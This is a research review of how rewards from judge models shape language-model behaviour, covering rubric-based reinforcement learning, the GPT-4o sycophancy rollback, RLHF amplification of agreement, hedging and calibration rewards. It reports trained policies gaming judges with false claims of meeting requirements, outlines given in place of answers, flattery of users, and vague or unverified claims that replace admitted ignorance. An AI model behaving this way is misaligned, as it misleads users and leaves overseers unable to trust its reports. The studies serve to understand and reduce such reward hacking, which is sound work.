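CHERRL shows that a policy will learn self-praise if a judge rewards it, but the CHERRL researchers chose what the judge would reward. Liu and Wang (2026), in *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence*, found something similar with an ordinary judge. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO, using rewards from several rubric-based judges. One of these, Rubric-ARM, compares two responses by reading them. Their own judge, ReVeR, scores each response separately and can run a short program to check requirements such as a word limit. They used two versions of ReVeR, one of which gave the model that writes the rubrics further reinforcement learning.

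They tested the trained policies on IFEval, a set of 541 prompts with requirements that a program can check, and counted some features of the responses.

| Policy | First line bold or a heading | Ends with a summary or self-assessment | Of these, claims compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 17 | 10 | 1 |
| Trained with Rubric-RM | 58 | 17 | 1 |
| Trained with Rubric-ARM | 117 | 133 | 56 |
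| Trained with ReVeR | 39 | 15 | 2 |
| Trained with ReVeR, further-trained rubric writer | 43 | 23 | 2 |

After training with Rubric-ARM, about a quarter of the responses ended with a summary or self-assessment, and a tenth explicitly claimed, often falsely, to have met the requirements. The share of responses that met every requirement in the prompt fell from 72.1% before training to 63.4% after.

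The additions themselves caused much of this drop. For example, a sentence of self-assessment at the end can break a requirement about how the response must end. IFEval also has a looser score, which accepts a response if it passes after its first line, its last line or its bold and italic marks are removed. The trained policy's accuracy was 75.4% on this score, 12.0 points higher than on the stricter one. The original model's accuracy was 74.5%, only 2.4 points higher. Without its additions, the trained policy therefore followed instructions about as well as the original model.

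The judge's difficulty with simple checks made this possible. A claim of compliance can influence a judge that only reads the response. In one example, a prompt asked for at least 15 occurrences of the letter "p", and the Rubric-ARM judge preferred a response with 13 over one with 16 in all six comparisons. ReVeR counted the letters with a program, which claims of compliance can't affect, and chose correctly every time.

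The training method mattered too. Liu and Wang also used Rubric-ARM's verdicts for DPO, and that policy followed instructions slightly better than the original model (73.9%). For each training pair, the judge chose the best and worst of eight responses from the original model. The original model claimed compliance in only 1 of its 541 test responses, so the training pairs probably contained few such claims. GRPO collects new responses as the policy changes, so a rare behavior can become more common. However, Liu and Wang trained each policy only once, so chance may account for some of the differences between judges.

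### Claims in place of an answer

Self-assessment does the most harm when it replaces the content it describes. In *OPD Before RL*, Wang, Shi and colleagues trained policies on science questions with a reward from a judge model, Qwen3-32B. One policy had first imitated complete answers by a larger teacher model, which could see the rubric and was told to maximise the score without mentioning it. After 600 steps of reinforcement learning, a search for telltale words and phrases flagged 75.2% of this policy's responses. One of them, which the judge gave full marks, was supposed to derive a formula from statistical physics. Instead, it described the derivation as complete and stated that the answer was at least 7,000 words long and met the rubric.

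The researchers then had the same judge grade the flagged responses again, with instructions to give no credit for bare claims and to quote the text that met each criterion. The average score over all responses fell from 0.830 to 0.404. Since only the flagged responses could lose points, they lost about 0.57 each.

Some of that loss may come from the stricter grading rather than the claims, because the other responses were graded less strictly. When a different judge, GPT-4o-mini, applied similarly strict instructions to every response on a separate set of questions, the differences between training methods were much smaller. A 7-billion-parameter policy that had started by imitating complete answers scored 0.815, compared with 0.829 for the researchers' preferred method.

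In the preferred method, called *on-policy distillation*, the policy writes its own responses and learns from the teacher's next-token probabilities at each point. It then goes through the same reinforcement learning as the other policy. After 600 steps, the search flagged only 1.7% of its responses, and regrading barely changed its score. Both policies were trained with the same judge's reward, so the reward alone did not determine whether the habit developed. The researchers suggest that the teacher's written answers may already have contained some claims of compliance, which the first policy imitated and the judge then reinforced.

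Changing the teacher's instructions did not solve the problem. In another run, the researchers asked the teacher for a complete answer and left out the instruction to maximise the score, but the policy that imitated it learned to write outlines. Asked why solid-state drives don't need defragmentation, it listed what an answer should discuss but explained none of it, and the judge gave it all 30 points. After 896 steps, 42.6% of responses matched a pattern for such outlines, and regrading reduced the average score from 0.677 to 0.362. An opening plan can be useful when it commits the policy to what follows, but this judge rewarded the plan whether or not the policy carried it out.

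False claims also weaken the training signal. After 600 steps, all eight responses to a prompt earned full marks in 41.2% of groups. In those groups, GRPO could not use the rubric score to favour the responses that actually contained an answer.

### Asking the judge if the answer is right

Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, used an even simpler judge. They asked a model "Is the answer correct?" and used the logarithm of the probability it gave to "Yes" as the reward. The policy, Qwen3-4B-Base, acted as its own judge throughout training. At first, accuracy on grade-school maths problems rose from roughly 30% to over 90%, about as high as when a program checked the answers.

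When the researchers continued training, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising. The reasoning became formulaic and less connected to the problem. Responses repeated the final answer many times or included empty justifications such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer". Averaging the verdicts of four different models did not prevent the collapse, because the policy learned wording that most of them accepted.

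Showing the judge the true answer for a small share of prompts did help. With 10%, accuracy stayed stable, and even with 1% it declined only slightly. Rentschler and Roberts think these cases anchor the judge's standard of correctness. Another reason so few were enough may be that the reward is the logarithm of the probability the judge gives to "Yes". If the judge has been shown the true answer and gives a wrong response a probability of 0.001, the reward is about −6.9, whereas a probability of 0.9 gives about −0.1. Their version of GRPO doesn't divide by the spread of rewards, so a rare exposed mistake can have a much larger effect than many small gains from persuasion.

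### Errors that need no self-praise

Self-praise is only one way to exploit a judge. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions, using either a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a stronger one (GPT-OSS-120B). Every 25 steps, they had three leading models check the criteria that the judge had newly credited. They counted a credit as wrong only if all three rejected it. With the weak judge, the share of wrong credits rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the stronger judge, it stayed between 15% and 28% and did not grow.

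The researchers sorted 53,447 wrong credits by the type of mistake the judge made. In 36.0% of cases, the response met only part of a criterion. In 34.6%, the judge credited something the response had implied or left out, and in 29.4% it accepted a related but different point. Claims of compliance may have caused some of these mistakes, but the categories don't identify causes. The proportions barely changed during training, so the policy seems to have exploited the judge's existing weaknesses more rather than finding new ones.

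A judge that applies the rubric correctly can still reward worse answers. In the medical run with the strong judge, the three leading models chose the trained policy's response on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric. Without it, they chose the original model's response on 78.4%. They rated the trained policy's answers as more complete, but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise. About 90.2% of the rubric weight rewarded a response for including something, and only 8.6% rewarded it for being correct or leaving something out. Such a rubric encourages a policy to add text, but doesn't reward text at the start of a response more than text at the end.

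Huang, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) tried to make rubrics harder to exploit. In *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors*, they trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model with more than 10,000 rubrics, looked for ways the model had gamed its scores, including flattery, and added criteria that penalised them. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) compares their trained model with the original and reports a clear improvement on Arena-Hard but lower scores on IFEval and IFBench. Training with Rubric-ARM had a similar mixed effect. These scores alone don't show whether added praise or summaries were the cause.

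*Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes randomly leaving out some criteria at each training step, so the policy can't adapt to one fixed list. This could make a particular criterion harder to exploit, but it may do less against a general claim to have met every requirement, because that claim could sway the judge whichever criteria remain.

### Praise at the end and headings at the start

Most of the self-praise in these experiments came at the end. The CHERRL researchers describe it as a postscript or closing comment added to an otherwise relevant answer. Some of this resulted from the experiment's design, since the HealthBench word bias rewarded a closing phrase. The researchers also based their text patterns on the instructions to the biased judges, and the self-praise patterns were written mainly to detect closing remarks.

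Liu and Wang's counts have a similar limitation. They counted self-assessments at the end of IFEval responses, but only bold lines and headings at the start. On a second benchmark, they counted compliance statements anywhere in a response and found them in 228 of 1,200 responses, compared with 14 before training. Some of these statements may have been openings, but the total doesn't show how many. The looser IFEval score restored 12.0 points of accuracy, but it makes allowances for first lines, last lines and emphasis together, so it doesn't isolate the effect of openings either.

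One reason to expect such claims at the end is that a policy can add a closing sentence without affecting the answer above it, whereas an opening sentence influences everything the policy writes next. Another is that such claims fit more naturally after an answer than before one. However, a judge model may reward even a bare opening phrase with no answer after it.

A claim's position also affects what we can learn from it about the reward. A claim in the last sentence can raise the score only by directly influencing the judge, because nothing follows it. A bold first line might also influence the judge directly, or it might help the policy organise its answer. Bold first lines became more common under all four GRPO rewards that Liu and Wang tested, including those that hardly increased self-assessment. This is stronger evidence that training with judge models changes openings than that it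 makes them persuasive.

The policy trained with Rubric-ARM gives some reason to think that presentation appealed to judges directly. Its Arena-Hard score rose by 9.1 points, but by only 2.5 after adjustment for style. Much of its apparent improvement therefore came from how the answers looked, though the adjustment covers the whole response, not just the first line.

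## Flattering openings and the GPT-4o update of April 2025

A policy can win over a human judge by flattering them, as well as by praising its own answer. Researchers call excessive praise of users or agreement with them *sycophancy*. In the best-known case, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in its chatbot ChatGPT, in April 2025 and withdrew it within days. Compliments such as "Great question" usually come at the start of a response, so sycophancy is an obvious place to look for openings shaped by reward. There is fairly good evidence that rewards can make a model more sycophantic, but much less that the opening plays a part.

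### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, its staff could see that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions given to a model before a conversation, to limit the damage. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

Just after the rollback, OpenAI said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had focused too much on short-term feedback while trying to improve the model's default personality. Its longer account of 2 May 2025, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, says that the company trains its models on a weighted mix of reward signals for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the response. The update combined several changes, including ones meant to make better use of user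 feedback, memory and fresher data. One of them added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been "holding sycophancy in check".

An invented example shows how this could happen. Suppose the older signals score a plain answer 0.10 higher than a flattering one on average, while users' ratings score the flattering one 0.15 higher. If ratings make up 30% of the total reward, the plain answer still leads by 0.025. If they make up 50%, the flattering answer leads by 0.025, so training now favours flattery even though neither signal has changed.

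OpenAI's tests before release mostly had good results. The small number of users who tried the new model in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on testing. The company's pre-release checks did not include a test for sycophancy. It released the model because of the users' response, and later called this the wrong decision. The A/B test relied partly on thumbs ratings, so it was poorly suited to finding a fault in a reward based on the same ratings.

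OpenAI then promised that behaviour problems could block a release even when A/B tests look good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests and give more weight to hands-on testing. It planned an optional trial phase for some updates and said it would publish known limitations with each update. In its first account, it had promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

The sycophancy appeared with the update, so something in the update probably caused it. OpenAI's "early assessment" was that each change may have contributed. The company did not report training the same model without the ratings signal or publish the weights, so rewarding thumbs-up ratings is a plausible but unproven main cause.

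Neither account says where in a response the flattery appeared. OpenAI also described the model as validating doubts, fuelling anger and encouraging impulsive actions. These are faults in the substance of a response and need not involve its first sentence.

### How a small tilt grows

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, explain how a slight preference for agreement can turn into a strong habit. They study responses that endorse a false belief the user has expressed. In their model of RLHF, training maximises the average reward minus a penalty for drifting from the starting model, and the penalty is divided by a number $\beta$. A larger $\beta$ therefore means more optimisation pressure. The best policy under this objective is

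$$\pi_\beta(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{\beta r(x,y)}}{Z_\beta(x)}$$

where $\pi_0$ is the starting model, $r$ is the reward, and $Z_\beta(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. Let $A$ be 1 if a response agrees with the false belief and 0 if it does not. Training makes agreement more common on that prompt exactly when

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\!\left[e^{\beta r} \mid A=1\right] > \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\!\left[e^{\beta r} \mid A=0\right]$$

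Both averages are over responses from the starting model. When $\beta$ is small, the condition reduces to agreeing responses earning a higher average reward than the others.

For example, suppose the starting model agrees with a false belief 20% of the time, and labellers prefer an agreeing response to a correcting one in 55% of comparisons. Under the standard formula for training a reward model, the agreeing response's reward is higher by the log of those odds, ln(0.55/0.45) ≈ 0.20. If all agreeing responses earn one reward and all correcting responses earn another, training multiplies the odds of agreement by $e^{0.20\beta}$.

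| Optimisation pressure (β) | Odds of agreement multiplied by | Responses that agree |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 20% |
| 1 | 1.2 | 23% |
| 5 | 2.7 | 41% |
| 10 | 7.4 | 65% |
| 20 | 55 | 93% |

The labellers' preference stays at 55% throughout. As with self-praise, though, training can only amplify agreement that the starting model sometimes shows.

Real rewards vary among agreeing responses and among correcting ones, and this can change the result. Suppose labellers prefer agreement 55% of the time in nine comparisons out of ten, but only 5% of the time in the tenth. The average log-odds are then about −0.11, so gentle training reduces agreement even though most comparisons favour it. Stronger training can also reverse the direction. Suppose correcting responses all get a reward of 0, while 99% of agreeing responses get −0.1 and 1% get 5. Agreeing responses then get slightly less on average,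 so gentle training makes them rarer. But at $\beta = 1$, the average of $e^{\beta r}$ is 2.4 for agreeing responses and 1 for correcting ones, so the few responses with a reward of 5 make agreement more common.

Shapira and colleagues tested how often public reward models score agreement above correction, using factual questions on which the user suggests a wrong answer or disputes the model's first one. They generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses for each prompt, and the agreeing responses had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. They then sampled several responses from a model and kept the highest-scoring one. As they drew more samples, agreement became more common on the prompts where agreeing responses had scored higher and less common on the rest. This procedure tests the same prediction, although it selects responses instead of training a policy.

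The condition holds for any feature a response either has or lacks, so $A$ could also mark responses that open with a compliment. A positive gap would then predict more compliments after training, whether the judge rewarded the compliment itself or the text that usually follows it.

### The tilt in preference data

Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the preference for agreement is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the response, since someone who holds a false belief may favour an answer that agrees with it. ChatGPT's thumbs ratings come from the users who wrote the prompts.

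In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) looked for this preference in three public datasets. A language model graded how strongly each response challenged or endorsed the user's claims, and judged whether those claims were valid. The table shows how often the preferred response was more or less agreeable than the alternative. The remaining pairs were ties.

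| Dataset | Who chose | More agreeable | Less agreeable | Gap | Gap for invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers acting as the user | 35.5% | 24.9% | +10.6% | +3.4% |
| Chatbot Arena | Users of the website | 28.4% | 19.8% | +8.6% | +23.4% |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | 15.8% | 14.3% | +1.5% | −2.3% |

Excluding ties, people chose the more agreeable response about 59% of the time in the first two datasets and 52% in the third, so the 55% in the example above is realistic. But the preference was often strongest where agreement was appropriate, such as for valid factual claims. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data weaken the simple explanation that annotators generally prefer flattery. They add that a model could still learn from a dataset full of valid claims that agreement in general is rewarded.

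The large gap for invalid moral claims in Chatbot Arena fits the conjecture about people who rate answers to their own prompts. But the datasets also differ in their prompts, models and instructions, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of who did the rating. The researchers also did not train models on these preferences.

They trained a small Llama model with GRPO and rubric-based judges. They picked 20 values that seemed likely to make a judge favour sycophancy, such as supportiveness and social harmony. For each value, they wrote one rubric that emphasised it and another that suppressed it. The difference in inappropriate agreement between the two kinds of training grew from 0.34 percentage points at step 10 to 1.66 at step 500 and 2.95 at step 1,000. The amplification theory predicts this kind of growth, though the effect was modest. The emphasised rubrics led to inappropriate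 agreement in 39.9% of responses, compared with 37.9% under a neutral judge. With 20 randomly chosen values, the differences went in both directions.

Sycophancy can increase without any change in training. When the researchers placed a one-paragraph profile of the user directly before a question, inappropriate agreement rose by an average of 7 percentage points across 14 models. OpenAI had also said that ChatGPT's memory of a user worsened sycophancy in some cases, although it had no evidence of a broad effect.

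### Praise without agreement

Agreement and praise are separate behaviours. A model can call a question brilliant and then correct the mistake in it, or accept the mistake without any compliment. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, tested whether models represent the two separately. They used simple sums and facts that the models knew, and varied whether the user's claim was true and whether the response praised the user. For each behaviour, they averaged the model's internal activity separately over examples with and without it, and took the difference between the two averages as the direction for that behaviour.

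The direction for praise was nearly at right angles to the directions for true and false agreement. The researchers then added each direction to a model's activity as it wrote. In Qwen3-30B, the praise direction changed the rate of praise by an average of 9.3 percentage points, while the largest change in either kind of agreement averaged 0.4 points. The effects were less separate in Llama-3.1-8B, where the figures were 38.8 and 7.9.

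This is weak evidence that compliments do not lead a model to agree. The study defined praise as coming before or around the answer, so if compliments often led to agreement, the Qwen model should have agreed more. But the intervention changed the model's internal activity, not just its opening line. A small effect could also have gone unnoticed. If one extra compliment in 25 had led the model to accept a false claim, agreement would have risen by less than 0.4 points.

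*Sycophantic Praise* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2026), by the same group, measured how often released models praise too much. Each test case paired a user of a certain expected ability with a contribution of known quality. A labelling model scored the praise in every sentence of the response. The researchers then subtracted the amount the contribution deserved, which they estimated with a formula fitted to their own judgements. For example, "Great job" might be appropriate for a five-year-old who gets a sum right, but excessive for an engineer who does the same.

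Claude Sonnet 4.6 praised excessively in 41.9% of responses about moral reasoning but only 1.3% of those about economics. On moral reasoning, the rate was 53.9% for GPT-5.4 and 67.7% for DeepSeek V4 Flash. When the researchers labelled a sample by hand, they found excessive praise in 29.6% of Claude's moral-reasoning responses and 49.6% of GPT-5.4's, compared with 3.8% and 0% in economics. The rates differ between the two methods, but both show much more excessive praise in moral reasoning than in economics.

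The models also adjusted their praise very little to what the user had contributed. GPT-5.4 should have given the most deserving tenth of cases about 200 times as much praise as the least deserving tenth, but it gave them only about four times as much. Most of the excess came from calling ordinary contributions insightful or sophisticated. All four models tested gave excessive praise more often when asked "What do you think?", with the rate for Qwen3 30B rising from 20.4% to 37.7%.

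The low rates of praise in economics might reflect correctness rewards, since a program can check such answers, or they might arise because the answer to an exam question gives a model less to compliment than a moral argument does. The study tested only finished models, not earlier versions, so it cannot show that any reward produced the praise. It also reports rates only for complete responses, although its sentence-level labels could show how much of the praise came at the start.

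### What a compliment at the start might earn

No published experiment appears to have added or removed only an opening compliment and measured the change in the reward or in the rest of the answer. The closest test of the direct effect on the judge is in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025), which had GPT-4o rewrite answers to 100 opinionated questions to be more agreeable, and then rewrite them again without the agreeable language. One sample rewrite begins "You're absolutely right to ask about exercise!" Language models prompted as judges preferred the agreeable version about 75–85% of the time, while people preferred it about half the time.

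Four trained reward models favoured the agreeable answers about as often as people did, so the incentive to flatter may be much stronger with a prompted judge than with a trained reward model. But the rewriting changed whole answers and mixed praise with agreement, so it is unclear how much of the effect, if any, comes from an opening compliment.

Data from users are even less specific. Arena, which publishes the Chatbot Arena leaderboard, found that responses with a very positive tone beat neutral ones 64% of the time. But better answers might also tend to have a more positive tone, and the classification covered the whole conversation, not just the opening. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) controlled the tone by giving GPT-5.4-mini different instructions and assigning users to the versions at random. Users rated a version told to put accuracy before agreement as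 less respectful and less satisfying than the ordinary model. However, versions told to be sycophantic scored no better than the ordinary model, which was already fairly agreeable. If these ratings served as a reward, they would discourage bluntness, but there is little evidence that extra flattery would increase the reward. Each study had only about 50 people per version, so a small benefit could have gone undetected.

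A reward model can also penalise an empty opening. Nikulkov asked for the capital of Italy and scored the answers "Rome" and "It is Rome" token by token. The words "It is" lowered the score, which rose sharply once "Rome" appeared, but the one-word answer still finished higher. This is a single example with neutral filler, and a compliment might score differently.

How an opening affects the rest of the response probably depends on what it praises. After "You're right", the model has to either support the user's claim or take back its agreement, while "Great question" leaves the answer open. Duszenko (2026), in *Sycophantic Anchors*, measured how individual sentences of reasoning commit a model to a user's wrong answer. At each sentence boundary, the model continued the reasoning 20 times. A sentence counted as a commitment if including it lowered the share of correct answers by at least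 50 percentage points. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, such sentences were most common 5–15% of the way through the reasoning.

The commitment therefore tended to come early, but usually after the first few sentences, and it consisted of agreement rather than praise. The model had learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1, so the result does not show what a reward would select. Duszenko also reports 1,462 such sentences from only 101 sycophantic responses, an average of more than 14 each. Since the share of right answers cannot fall below zero, it would have to recover repeatedly within a single response, which is hard to reconcile with one early sentence settling the answer.

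## Hedging and guessing under different rewards

When a policy is unsure of an answer, it can agree with the user, guess, say that it doesn't know, or give a hedged answer. Training can push it towards any of these, depending on how the reward scores wrong answers, admissions of ignorance and hedges.

### When a guess pays

Suppose a right answer earns 1 and anything else earns 0. An answer with probability $p$ of being right then earns $p$ on average, while "I don't know" always earns 0, so even a guess with a one-in-a-hundred chance of being right has a higher average reward.

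Now suppose a wrong answer costs $k$, while "I don't know" still earns 0. Answering earns $p - k(1-p)$ on average, which is above zero only if

$$p > \frac{k}{1+k}$$

With a penalty of 1, the policy should answer only if it is more likely to be right than wrong. A penalty of 3 raises the threshold to 75%, and a penalty of 9 raises it to 90%.

Developers can get the same effect by rewarding abstention. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, so adding a constant to every reward changes nothing. If we add $k$ to all three rewards and divide by $1+k$, a right answer earns 1, a wrong one 0, and "I don't know" $k/(1+k)$. A reward of 0.75 for "I don't know" therefore creates the same incentive as a penalty of 3 for a wrong answer.

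These rewards govern whether the policy answers, not how it words the answer.

A simple outcome reward also discourages hedging in the sense of splitting one's bets. In the toy game in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026), a model must decide when to give up on a key and try a hammer. After two failures with the key, the hammer has a 57% chance of being the right tool. Always choosing it at that point succeeds 57% of the time, whereas choosing each tool in proportion to its odds succeeds only 51% of the time. The untrained models chose the hammer 56% of the time, close to its odds, and training raised this to 77%. After a single failure, when the key was still more likely to work, training reduced the hammer's share from 22% to 10%.

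### Refusals on problems without an answer

In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) tested how the simple reward affects admissions of ignorance. They used PPO to train four open models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on about 40,000 competition maths problems. Every prompt told the model to write "I don't know" as its final answer if it didn't know, but that answer earned no reward on these problems.

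The models were then tested on three sets of questions that have no answer. On a set of flawed word problems, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined to answer 30% before training and 8% after. Refusals fell for all four models, though refusals had been fairly rare to begin with. After training, the refusal rate was at most 2% in nine of the twelve combinations of model and question set. One problem described a row of consecutive numbers with one erased, but didn't give enough information to identify the missing number. A trained model assumed that there were 18 numbers and answered 37.

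The training problems all had answers, so abstaining could never earn a reward. In a second experiment, Shi and colleagues replaced 10% of the problems with unanswerable versions, for which only "I don't know" earned a reward. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct then declined to answer 85% of the unanswerable word problems and 99% of unanswerable factual questions, a type it had not seen in training. Its accuracy on grade-school maths was 85%, compared with 90% after ordinary training. The smallest model hardly changed until unanswerable problems made up 30% of the data.

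Such a mixture can also encourage indiscriminate refusal. If a share $m$ of the problems is unanswerable and the policy can't tell which, always refusing earns $m$, while always answering earns $(1-m)p$. Refusing is better when $p$ is below $m/(1-m)$. With 10% unanswerable problems, this threshold is 11%, so the incentive to refuse affects only very hard problems. With 50%, refusing everything beats answering everything at any accuracy below 100%. The trained models still solved many of the answerable problems, so they must have learned to distinguish the two kinds fairly well. But with half the data unanswerable, average accuracy fell from about 55% to 45% for Qwen2.5-7B, and from 36% to 25% for the Llama model.

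The experiment shows that an outcome reward can reduce refusals and that a different reward can restore them. It doesn't show where in a response either change appeared, because the researchers counted only final answers.

### A reward for stated confidence

A model can also give its best guess and say how likely the guess is to be right. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained a model to do this with a method called RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards). The model reasons, answers, and then states a confidence $q$ between 0 and 1. With $c$ equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

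$$R = c - (q - c)^2$$

Take an answer with a 60% chance of being right. If the model states 0.6, it earns 0.84 when right and −0.36 when wrong, or 0.36 on average. If it states 1.0, it earns 1 when right and −1 when wrong, or 0.20 on average. In general the average is

$$p^2 - (q - p)^2$$

so the best confidence to state is the true chance of success. An honest model also earns more from an answer with a higher chance of being right, so it has no reason to choose a worse answer whose failure is easier to predict. But $p^2$ is never negative. RLCR therefore rewards a model for guessing and labelling the guess honestly, rather than for abstaining.

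Some measures of calibration would not work here, because the model could earn more by answering wrongly on purpose. With the logarithmic score, another standard way to grade forecasts, an answer with an honest confidence of 60% would earn an average reward of about −0.07, while a deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of 0 would earn 0.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, and removed some relevant paragraphs so that the evidence was often incomplete. They trained another version on maths. The table compares the original model with versions trained with ordinary RLVR and with RLCR. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy, after sorting answers into ten bands of confidence.

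| Training data | Test data | Original model | RLVR | RLCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | HotpotQA | 39.7% right, error 0.53 | 63.0% right, error 0.37 | 62.1% right, error 0.03 |
| HotpotQA | Six other sets | 53.3% right, error 0.40 | 53.9% right, error 0.46 | 56.2% right, error 0.21 |
| Maths | Maths | 56.1% right, error 0.39 | 72.9% right, error 0.26 | 72.7% right, error 0.10 |
| Maths | Five other sets | 47.8% right, error 0.45 | 52.5% right, error 0.49 | 50.9% right, error 0.25 |

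Ordinary RLVR worsened calibration only on unfamiliar kinds of question. On familiar ones, calibration error fell, probably because more of the model's answers were right and not because it had become less confident. If a model always states 100% confidence, its calibration error equals its share of wrong answers. After RLVR on HotpotQA, 37% of the model's answers to HotpotQA questions were wrong, and the error was 0.37. On the six other question sets, 46.1% were wrong, and the error was 0.46. The model therefore seems to have stated nearly 100% confidence on every question.

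Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026), in *CALIBER*, found the same pattern with different models. After RLVR on maths, their 7-billion-parameter model correctly answered 38.6% of the graduate-level science questions in GPQA. Its calibration error on these questions rose from 0.419 to 0.609, again close to the share of wrong answers.

These claims of certainty must be a side effect of training the reasoning and the answer, because the reward did not directly favour them. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) notes that RLVR leaves the stated confidence unsupervised. A confidence score written after the answer can't change whether the answer is right, and Damani and colleagues asked their RLVR model for a score only when they tested it.

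Not every comparison favours RLCR. In *Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning*, Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2026) report a higher average calibration error on five maths benchmarks for RLCR (0.189) than for GRPO with a plain correctness reward (0.130). But they used the confidence that the RLCR model stated, while for GRPO they trained a small network to estimate confidence from the model's internal activity. The comparison can't show which reward produced more honest statements, because whether a model counts as overconfident depends on how researchers measure its confidence. On the MATH-500 benchmark, GRPO raised the error from 0.132 to 0.203, and by the internal estimate all of the error was underconfidence.

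### How judges respond to doubt

An approval reward can discourage hedges directly, because the judge reads them. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), Zhou, Hwang and colleagues looked for this bias in four preference datasets that developers then used for RLHF. Hedges appeared in 4.47% of the preferred texts and 5.02% of the rejected ones. Confident phrases such as "I'm certain" were also slightly more common in rejected texts. So the raters disliked expressed doubt, but they did not favour expressed certainty over a plain statement.

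The researchers also gave a public reward model questions about capital cities, each followed by only the start of an answer, such as "I think it's". Plain openings scored 4.03 on average, confident ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86. In a separate test, 25 people saw only similar openings and chose whether to rely on the response or look up the answer. They chose to rely on the response about 90% of the time after a plain or confident opening, and to look up the answer about 90% of the time after a hedged one.

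These tests isolate how an opening hedge directly affects the judge, since no later tokens follow for it to influence. But a reward model's score for unfinished text may be close to arbitrary, and choosing whether to rely on an answer differs from rating it. Zhou and colleagues also found that base models in the GPT-3 and Llama 2 families used more hedges than confident phrases, while their RLHF-trained counterparts did the opposite. This fits the bias in the ratings, though they did not train a model to test the connection.

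More recent evidence suggests that people penalise a hedge even when the answer is right. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), adding hedges only to an assistant's wrong turns in a dialogue reduced people's acceptance of those turns from 59% to 34%. When the assistant instead chose where to hedge based on its own uncertainty, it sometimes hedged correct turns, and acceptance of those turns fell from 87% to 49%. The hedges helped people catch mistakes, but a reward based on acceptance would discourage hedging whether the turn was right or wrong.

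### Vagueness and admitted ignorance

In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) found that Llama models used more vague wording after RLHF that targeted users' immediate satisfaction, although RLHF might be expected to reduce such wording if judges dislike doubt. The title comes from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who defined bullshit as speech produced with indifference to whether it is true. In one test, the model acted as a shopping assistant with a table of product features, while the customer could see only the prices.

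After RLHF, over 80% of responses got a perfect satisfaction rating, an increase of 48%. But a language model that labelled the responses also found more of four kinds of misleading wording:

- Weasel words, meaning vague qualifiers that avoid a firm claim, rose by 26.8%.
- Empty rhetoric rose by 39.8%.
- Unverified claims rose by 55.6%.
- Selective truths, which are literally true but leave out what matters, rose by 57.8%.

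All four also increased on a broader set of assistant tasks, by about 8–10%, and on political questions, by about 4–10%.

The labels are subjective. When Liang and colleagues asked people to apply them, the raters agreed with one another only slightly more than they would by chance, although the labelling model matched the majority's view in 70–90% of cases. A second analysis is easier to trust because it compares the assistant's claims about a feature with what its table showed. The results below are for Llama-3-8b.

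| What the table showed | Claimed the product had the feature | Said the feature was unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Feature present | 87.5% before, 97.8% after | 8.8% before, 1.0% after |
| No information | 20.9% before, 84.5% after | 62.3% before, 9.7% after |
| Feature absent | 11.8% before, 67.9% after | 26.3% before, 6.3% after |

When the table had no information, the model almost stopped admitting ignorance, even though weasel words had become more common. The researchers also estimated what the model "believed" from the probabilities it gave on a multiple-choice question about the feature. After RLHF, its claims followed those probabilities less closely. They conclude that the model had mainly become less committed to reporting the facts, rather than more confused about them.

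Caution can take the form of *warranted doubt*, which tells the reader that a claim is less likely to be true, or *protective vagueness*, which makes a claim harder to refute whether or not there is reason to doubt it. Suppose a customer asks whether a phone is waterproof and the listing doesn't say. "The listing doesn't say" expresses warranted doubt and may disappoint the customer. "Many users find it handles everyday conditions well" is protective vagueness, and it may please the customer while committing the assistant to nothing. An approval reward can reduce warranted doubt and increase protective vagueness, so the results from 2024 and 2025 don't conflict. Zhou and colleagues counted phrases such as "I'm not sure, maybe", while Liang and colleagues' weasel words include "studies suggest" and "may help in some cases".

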